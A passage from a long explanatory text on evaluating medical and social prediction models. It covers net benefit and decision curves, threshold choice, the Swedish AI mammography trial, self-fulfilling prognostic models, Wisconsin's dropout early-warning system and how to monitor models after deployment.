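P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t)

which falls to 0 when t reaches P.

| Threshold | A miss, relative to a false alarm | Test A | Test B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad | 0.087 | 0.059 | **0.091** | 0 |
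| 5% | 19 times | **0.074** | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 times | **0.057** | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.015 | **0.048** | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 times | −0.039 | **0.039** | −0.286 | 0 |

Below a threshold of about 1.6%, the best policy is to skip the tests and treat everyone. Test A is best from there to 10.7%, and test B from 10.7% to 54.5%. Above that, the doctor should treat no one. At 30%, test A does more harm than good, even though it finds nine in ten of the ill patients. (A and B give yes-or-no answers, so their counts stay the same in every row. A model that predicts probabilities would flag fewer people as the threshold rose.)

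The comparison should run across a row, not down a column, because each row applies to people with different values. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) think much of the confusion about these plots would disappear if researchers labelled the horizontal axis "preference" and the vertical axis "benefit". They recommend using a model if it has the highest benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. Neither A nor B has the highest benefit across the whole range from 5% to 20%.

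### Thirty-two measures and one ovarian cancer model

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures of how well a medical model performs. The Lancet Digital Health published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

They checked each measure against two conditions. It should be proper, meaning that no set of wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also either measure only statistical performance or weigh the consequences of errors correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both conditions, 14 met one, and F1 met neither.

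All 11 measures based on counting right and wrong classifications, including accuracy, turned out to be improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the share of patients who are ill. Suppose, for example, that every patient in a group has a 20% risk and the threshold is 10%. A model that correctly gives everyone a 20% risk leads the doctor to treat them all. Four in five of those decisions count as mistakes, so the model's accuracy is 20%. A model that wrongly gives everyone a 5% risk leads the doctor to treat no one, and its accuracy is 80%. Net benefit ranks the correct model higher, at 0.111 compared with 0 for the wrong one.

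Net benefit also misses some errors, because it depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls. With a threshold of 10%, a model could predict 90% for a patient whose risk is 11% without changing its score. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call net benefit semi-proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can score as well as the correct ones but no better.

The AUC is also semi-proper, but for a different reason. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though doctors who followed the new figures would treat hardly anyone. Van Calster and colleagues still reject the common complaint that the AUC is misleading when a disease is rare. They consider it a sound measure of how well a model distinguishes ill people from healthy ones, as long as nobody takes a high value as proof that the model is useful.

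They illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a more conservative one. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the model had an AUC of 0.91. Surgeons using the commonly recommended threshold of 10% would have chosen advanced surgery for 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. That gives a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443.

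Advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.428, so the model's lead is much smaller than its AUC might lead one to expect. The model would have spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation, but 20 women with malignant tumours would have had the conservative one. If each of those 20 errors counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, together they cancel out 180 of the 296 operations avoided. The model still beat both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

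ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved every strictly proper measure but made nearly all the summary measures of classification, including accuracy, markedly worse. The correction raised the predicted risks, which put more women above the 10% threshold. The model then found more of the malignant tumours but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed tumour. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the uncorrected one.

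Another way to handle such an error is to keep the probabilities and move the cut-off. When a miss was counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off that led to the least total harm among these women was 6% instead of 10%, as expected when a model understates risk. This works for one decision at one hospital, but a patient who wants to know her own risk would still get the wrong number.

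Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUC
- a plot of predicted against observed risk, to show calibration
- net benefit with a decision curve, or another measure of clinical usefulness
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the condition

A model with poor discrimination may need better predictors, and one with poor calibration may not fit the place where doctors are using it. Of these three measures, only net benefit bears directly on whether anyone should act on the model's predictions.

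### Where the threshold range comes from

A decision curve can reflect patients' values only through the choice of thresholds, and researchers often choose them carelessly. A 2019 literature review of 50 published analyses found that 54% had not selected an appropriate range of thresholds, although 81% had clearly reported the decision at issue. Even a range that meets the review's standard may not come from patients. The 5% to 40% range for ADNEX came from discussions with clinicians in different countries.

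Plotting a model's net benefit at every threshold from 0 to 100% is a common mistake. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* points out that no reasonable person would demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so the net benefit at that threshold is irrelevant.

Other researchers derive the range of thresholds from their data. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* used thresholds from 47.5% to 87.5%, which is within 20 percentage points of the share of participants who were impaired (about 67.5%). Using a threshold of 87.5% means counting a false alarm about a healthy person as seven times as bad as missing an impaired one, which is odd for a screening test. Recruiting healthier participants would also have shifted the range, even if nobody's values had changed.

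*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defined the reasonable thresholds as those at which its model beat both treating everyone and treating no one. This definition is circular, because any model that beats both at some thresholds will beat both at every threshold counted as reasonable.

Better practice takes little extra work. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots a wide range of threshold probabilities but interprets only 5% to 30%, a range chosen in advance. It explains that a 5% threshold treats missing a malignancy as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for expert review, and a 30% threshold as about 2.3 times as bad. A patient could disagree with those ratios, which would be hard to do with a range given as "prevalence ±20 points". To get the range from patients, researchers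 would have to use the elicitation methods described earlier.

### Mixed preferences, graded treatments and several outcomes

When the curves cross within the range of reasonable thresholds, a hospital that can afford only one test has to weigh some patients' preferences against others'. Suppose some of its patients have a threshold of 10% and the rest 20%. Averaged over all patients, test A's net benefit is higher only if at least 94% of them have the lower threshold, because B's lead at 20% is much larger than A's lead at 10%.

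That average assumes that a true positive is worth the same to everybody. If we assume instead that a false alarm is equally bad for everybody, the figure falls to 87%. We cannot tell from patients' thresholds which assumption is right, just as we could not tell from Ann's and Ben's choices whose feelings were stronger.

In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) propose a weighted average over a rescaled decision curve and criticise earlier methods that took the area under the curve. Their measure also suits treatments that come in degrees. To prevent heart disease, for example, a doctor might recommend exercise at a low risk, a cheap drug at a higher risk and closer monitoring at a still higher one, so the model informs several decisions with different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on two models for cardiovascular prevention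 and recommend it as a supplement to the decision curve.

Some models predict more than two outcomes. Quintana and colleagues studied models that estimate the level of dehydration in patients at a hospital in Bangladesh. They split the outcome into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dehydration is severe, and calculated an average net benefit for each. They then combined the averages, weighting each by how much its question matters. By this measure, their models for older and younger patients both did better than following the World Health Organization's rules, treating everyone, or treating no one.

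A single number makes models easy to rank, but a model that scores well overall can still do badly on the question a particular patient cares about. The number also depends on two sets of weights, one for the thresholds and one for the questions, and someone has to choose both.

### The cost ratio at which a preference flips

Researchers who do not know people's values can still report the ratio at which the better option changes. Test A gives 250 more false alarms than test B but finds 30 more ill patients, so it is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 250/30, or about 8.3, times as bad as a false alarm. A patient may not know whether her ratio is 9 or 15, but test A is better for her in both cases.

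Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this idea to bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require a cash deposit. A risk score based on the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history produces a recommendation. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. A false positive is requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, and a false negative is releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

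False positives are hard to count, because once a judge has required cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Randomly assigning whether the judge sees the score solves part of this problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 people in each group, 700 are released without bail and behave well when the judge does not see the score, and 680 when the judge does. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well, so about 20 more people must have faced unnecessary bail when the judge saw the score. Using this method, the researchers found that seeing the score made no significant difference to the judges' errors.

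Comparing the judges with the score alone is harder, because judges made the final decision in every case. Judges who didn't see the score required cash bail in about 15% of the cases where it recommended release, and we can't know what would have happened if they had released those defendants without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. They counted the judges as better only if the judges' results beat the score's best possible result by more than chance could explain.

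For missed court dates, the judges were better if unneeded bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, which means requiring cash only when the chance of a missed date is at least 62%. For violent crime, they were better if unneeded bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime, which means requiring cash only when the chance of a violent crime is at least 26%. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

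This result is more useful than a bare statement that judges are more accurate, but it does not cover many people's views. A ratio of 0.35 means that a violent crime is about three times as bad as unneeded bail. The data do not settle the comparison for someone who thinks it is ten times as bad, which is hardly an extreme opinion. The figures also come from interim results, and the comparison was inconclusive for some groups, including women, on missed court dates and new crimes in general.

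A single ratio also doesn't show whom each mistake harms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the bail study, notes that the two kinds of error can hurt different parties, as they do with loans. In bail decisions, the person who has to find the money is rarely the one who would be the victim of a crime. Reporting the ratio at which the preference flips lets both sides see whether their disagreement affects the choice, though it does not settle whose ratio should count.

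### The Swedish mammography trial

Sometimes almost any set of values leads to the same choice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist.

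| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The first, second and last rows come from an earlier report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), and the false alarms are calculated from its recall figures. After adjusting for the slightly different group sizes, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers and raised about 0.1 more false alarms per 1,000 women. If false alarms are truly no more common with AI, then AI-supported screening is better for anyone who thinks missed cancers and false alarms are both bad, however they weigh one against the other.

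Chance could have made the AI look slightly better than it is. But even at the least favourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals for both cancers and false alarms, AI-supported screening would cause fewer than four extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found, and few women would object to that.

The Google system evaluated in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows how values come back into the decision when a model finds more cancers but clears fewer healthy women. Compared with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, it raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women, while the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared fell from 95.2% to 94.3%. That works out at about five more false alarms for each extra cancer. Of the ten people whom Ali and colleagues questioned about cancer diagnosis, eight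 would have accepted this, but two thought a miss only about twice as bad as a false alarm and would have preferred the radiologist. (A second radiologist would catch some of these false alarms before anyone recalled the woman.)

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, however. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has surgery for one of these is harmed by the treatment and gains nothing. This is called overdiagnosis, and a net benefit calculation does not account for it if the analyst counts every detected cancer as a true positive of equal value.

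The Swedish trial's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Including cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening, the AI group had 420 cancers and the standard group 355. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have started with about the same number. Most of the 65 extra cancers must therefore be due to chance or be cancers that would otherwise have come to light later or never. They also affect the trial's headline comparison, in which AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI figure to 77%.

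Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 23 more that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the 23 were of the most aggressive grade, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, counts it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection is meant to find cancers like these, but a cancer that was never going to spread would look the same.

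The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is better evidence, because overdiagnosis cannot lower it. It was 12% lower with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a reduction due to AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

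How much overdiagnosis is acceptable depends on how women weigh the harm of needless treatment against the benefit of an early diagnosis. If they weigh the two equally, the extra detection is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of the additional cancers are harmless. If they give the benefit four times as much weight, up to 80% could be harmless. Later screening rounds should help estimate the actual share, since cancers that the AI merely found early should be missing from the next round. The trial tested one AI system on one type of machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, so other screening programmes will need to check their own results after they adopt the system.

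## Checking what happens to people after deployment

A model can have a high net benefit on past data and still help no one. The calculation assumes that acting on a true positive helps, and records of who fell ill or dropped out cannot show whether it does. To find out, the decision-maker has to track what happens to people after deployment and compare it with what would have happened without the system.

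### Risk and benefit

A dropout model estimates how likely a student is to leave school if nothing changes. A school deciding who should get a tutor needs to know the treatment effect, which is how much a tutor would change that likelihood. The students most likely to drop out may not be the ones a tutor would help most.

| Group of 100 students | Drop out without a tutor | Drop out with a tutor | Dropouts prevented |
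|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Middle risk | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Lowest risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If the school can tutor 100 students, tutoring those at highest risk prevents 2 dropouts, while tutoring the middle group would prevent 15. Perhaps the students at highest risk have to earn money for their families, which a tutor cannot change. A more accurate risk model would identify these students more reliably, but it wouldn't make tutoring more effective for them.

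*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that tested reminders to renew financial aid applications on over 53,000 college students. In one year, reminding everyone raised the share who filed early by an average of 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to file was counterproductive, and reminders helped most among students with a middling likelihood of filing. The researchers estimate that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would achieve about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone. This implies an average gain of about 9.6 points for the chosen half and 3.2 for the rest.

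Treatment effects are much harder to estimate than risks, because each student either gets the reminder or doesn't, and nobody sees the other result. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined how much this matters, using five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk.

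When the estimates of treatment effect were good, choosing people by treatment effect did substantially better than choosing by risk, even for a policymaker who cared most about the worst-off. But Sharma and Wilder had to simulate good estimates by letting the model see part of the results in advance, because most of the trials had too little data to produce them otherwise. So for now, risk is often a defensible guide to who should get help, provided that someone checks whether the help works.

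There can also be moral reasons to use it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that people may want help to go to those in greatest need even when others would gain more from it. The American lung score balances urgency against expected survival for a similar reason.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of its side effects, and decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for these patients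 and the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind (the numbers are invented) and radiotherapy does not help those with slow-growing tumours live longer.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
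| After the model: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model now better separates patients who survive from those who die because the centre has withheld treatment from the patients it expected to do badly. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But developers usually correct poor calibration by retraining the model on recent cases. The new version would predict 20%, which would make withholding radiotherapy look even more reasonable.

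Conversely, a useful model can look inaccurate after deployment. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, doctors give them a drug nobody was getting before, and heart attacks in that group fall to the same level as in everyone else. The model's predictions now look worthless, and a hospital that judged it by its AUC might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation.

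| Whom doctors treat after the launch | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes two groups of patients, in the same proportions before and after deployment. Real hospitals are more complicated. The researchers offer the table as a way to review models already in use, not as a substitute for a trial.

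They also prove, under the same assumptions, that a model calibrated both before and after its launch has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference to that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in calling such a model useless for decisions, because the proof covers only the predicted outcome and patients also care about other outcomes. If the cancer centre had stopped treating the *slow-growing* tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

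The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also find that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance, which would miss this kind of harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change what they predict, endorses their main recommendation to design models to improve outcomes and test whether they do.

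### Which treatment does the prediction assume?

The radiotherapy model's figures were accurate only while every patient was getting radiotherapy. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows how often such assumptions go unstated. Most medical models learn from records that include some patients who had already received the treatment in question. Developers usually deal with this in one of three ways, each of which has what the paper calls a causal blind spot.

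Some developers include the treatment as a predictor. A New Zealand model of heart disease does this with blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. This is probably because people who take the drugs had worse health to begin with, in ways the model does not record, rather than because she would be safer without them.

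Other prediction studies use data only from patients who had the treatment, or only from those who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 had data only on patients whom doctors had put on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whom to put on it.

The third way is to ignore treatment altogether. A model of deaths from pneumonia, meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, rated people with asthma as low-risk. They had probably survived because hospitals gave them intensive care. Sending them home because of this rating would have removed the care that made their risk low. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins, has a milder form of the problem. Some people in its data started statins later, so a low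 score does not necessarily mean a person would be safe without them.

Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state exactly what a prediction refers to:

- the people it is for, all of whom could have any of the treatments under consideration
- the moment of the decision, and the predictors available then
- the outcome, and the period it covers
- the treatment the prediction assumes, such as "if this person does not start statins"

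Developers should also explain how people came to be in the data, who got the treatment and why, how the analysis allowed for differences between treated and untreated people, and what assumptions it required. A doctor could then see whether a 10% risk means 10% without treatment or 10% with whatever treatment such patients usually got. Only the first figure can be used to judge whether a patient would be safe without treatment. Stating the assumptions lets others check them, though the estimate may still be wrong.

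### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction began running a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It used more than 40 pieces of information about each middle-school student, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race, to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. Schools saw a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state advised them to attend to high-risk students first but did not prescribe what to do.

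*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. It compared predictions made in eighth grade, at about age 13, with later outcomes for about 215,000 students. The system was good at ranking students by risk, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk.

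To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students were almost identical except for their labels, so any sudden jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label and whatever schools did in response. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

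| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A true gain of five points would be worth having. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade and labelled about 11% of them high-risk, so if all of these benefited equally, roughly 350 more students a year would graduate on time. But the data are also consistent with no gain. The estimate comes from 1,888 students near the cut-off, and the effect on students far below it could be quite different. Earlier randomised trials of warning systems elsewhere, one in 73 schools and another in 41, were no more encouraging. In the 73-school trial, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not.

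Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. Each model picked out the 11% of students it ranked as most at risk. Of these students, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

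That conclusion depends on how the help works. If it instead rescues one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, it would add 4.9 percentage points for the individual model's list, where 39% would fail, and 4.0 for the school-level list, where 32% would. The individual model's gain would be about a fifth larger, but both gains are small and uncertain, so the difference is not much. The school-level list also misses struggling students at good schools. But it needs far less personal data, and it can direct help that no individual can receive alone, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

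Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding help that works is harder than finding the students who need it. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the department had tried to fund help for students in 2011 by asking for $20 million in grants to struggling districts. The governor cut the grants from the budget, and the department began piloting DEWS the next year.

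### False alarms and the students' accounts

The Markup, a news site, found that nearly three-quarters of the students whom DEWS expected not to graduate on time did graduate on time. The state's cut-off was a 78.5% chance of graduating on time, or a 21.5% risk of not doing so, and a risk threshold this low produces false alarms by design. By the threshold formula, it treats missing a student in trouble as about 3.7 times as bad as flagging one who would have been fine. Most flagged students should then graduate on time even if nobody helps them. That may be sensible if a flag leads only to a friendly visit. However, the state chose 78.5% to balance the number of students under each label, without considering how a false alarm might harm a student.

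The errors also differed by race. For *False Alarm* (2023), Feathers obtained a summary of the department's own 2021 analysis, in which the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. Among students with the same 80% chance of graduating, White students got scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White students first.

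Both can be true if the department measured what share of eventual graduates the system had flagged. The following example is invented, but its graduation rates are close to Wisconsin's.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 500 | 50 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 300 (60% of those flagged) | 35 (70% of those flagged) |
| All who graduate on time | 750 | 945 |
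| Share of graduates whom the system had flagged | 40% | 4% |

Flags are wrong more often for White students, but Black students who go on to graduate are ten times as likely as White graduates to have been flagged. Which disparity matters more depends on what a flag does. If it brings help, the complaint is that Black students wait longer for it than equally needy White students, while if it brings stigma, the complaint is that successful Black students bear far more of it.

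In practice it seems to have brought both. At Bradford High School in Kenosha, staff used the list to choose 30 to 40 incoming students for summer visits, bringing T-shirts and their own contact details. In Racine, middle schools once used it to pick students for a programme that sent disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A superintendent told The Markup that the state had "just handed us the data". Of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey, 38% used the predictions.

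Most students did not know the system existed. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, who helped found a Black Student Union at their school near Milwaukee, learned of it from a reporter. Newton wrote in The Markup that the words "high risk" discourage students who are already struggling. Townsend thought the state should use the predictions to improve schools like the ones she had attended in north Milwaukee, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues recommend. A few interviews cannot show how common such reactions are, but they describe a harm that graduation statistics would not measure. The department's spokesperson replied that the analysis was not racist and reflected an unequal society.

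In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts it was pausing DEWS and a related system, and withdrew the scores. Its letter said the department wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention fairness or graduation rates. The page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still says the department is evaluating the systems' future.

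The department's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) reports a fourth year of growth in 2024–25. The growth began before the withdrawal, and students who graduated on time in 2025 had already passed through the grades in which DEWS scored them, so the figures don't show that the withdrawal improved graduation or that the scores were never needed.

### Whether staff follow the score

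In Wisconsin, a prediction could help a student only if someone read it and acted on it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues studied this step at a highly selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Admissions officers there saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the university would have been to admit similar applicants in the past. They used the scores to decide where to focus, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

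The researchers built two models that differed only in whether they were trained on one or two past years of applications. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. This made the experiment easier to justify ethically, because nobody got a score from a model known to be worse.

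Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which score they saw, and their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But because admission rates were so low, an effect of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

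The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them while sensibly disregarding small differences. The experiment cannot show which, and the difference matters because the university could drop the model and lose nothing if the officers ignored the scores. Every application came with a score, so the results also do not show whether having one improved the decisions.

Other studies that Lee and colleagues review show that staff can improve or worsen an algorithm's results. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommendation and set harsher bail when the defendant was Black. Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't guarantee fairness or accuracy, and testing the model alone can't show whether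 staff will make its results better or worse.

### A monitoring procedure

When a system fails to help people, these steps would let a decision-maker tell whether the problem is the prediction, what staff do with it, or the help itself.

1. **Before launch, write down what the system should change.** For a dropout system, this could be the share of flagged students who graduate on time, together with how they feel about school. State which action the prediction should trigger and what treatment it assumes.

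2. **Record actions as well as outcomes.** Keep the score, whether anyone looked at it, what they did and what happened next, including for people the system did not flag. Wisconsin could count how many districts logged in, but a login does not distinguish a summer visit from a separate classroom.

3. **Keep a randomised comparison where that is ethical.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others. Comparing results before and after a launch is weaker, because other things change at the same time. Randomising is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the system helps, when there is not enough help for everyone who qualifies, or when two versions seem equally good. It is wrong to withhold something already known to work.

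4. **Compare groups by both kinds of harm.** Find out who missed help they needed and who got a label they did not need. A single false alarm rate would have shown only half of the problem in Wisconsin.

5. **Ask the affected people again.** Repeat the original questions at fixed intervals, and whenever circumstances change. Blood tests for fetal DNA, for example, reduced what the reassurance from amniocentesis was worth. If people now weigh the errors differently, the threshold should move. In Wisconsin, officials would have had to start by telling students that the system existed.

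6. **Name in advance the result that would end the system.** Include a date, and a person with the authority to act.

A randomised comparison would have been feasible in Wisconsin. A trial needs about 1,250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 75%. The state was labelling about 7,000 students in each grade as high-risk every year, so one year's students would have been enough. Assigning whole schools at random would take more students, because students at the same school tend to have similar results, but it would stop staff from applying what they learned from one student's score to another. The results would still have taken more than four years, so the state would also have needed earlier signs, such as attendance.

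The last step is the easiest to postpone. The department knew about the racial gap in false alarms in 2021, but by the time of Feathers' report in 2023 it had not told schools and had apparently not changed the algorithm. Suppose it had decided at the start that DEWS must raise graduation among high-risk students by at least three points to justify its costs. The department would end the system if the interval for the estimated gain were entirely below three, and keep it if the interval were entirely above. Perdomo and colleagues found an interval from −2 to 11.6, which includes three, so this rule would not settle the matter. A stopping rule therefore also has to cover unclear evidence. For instance, the state could commit to running a randomised trial with the next year's students and switching the system off if the trial does not show a gain.
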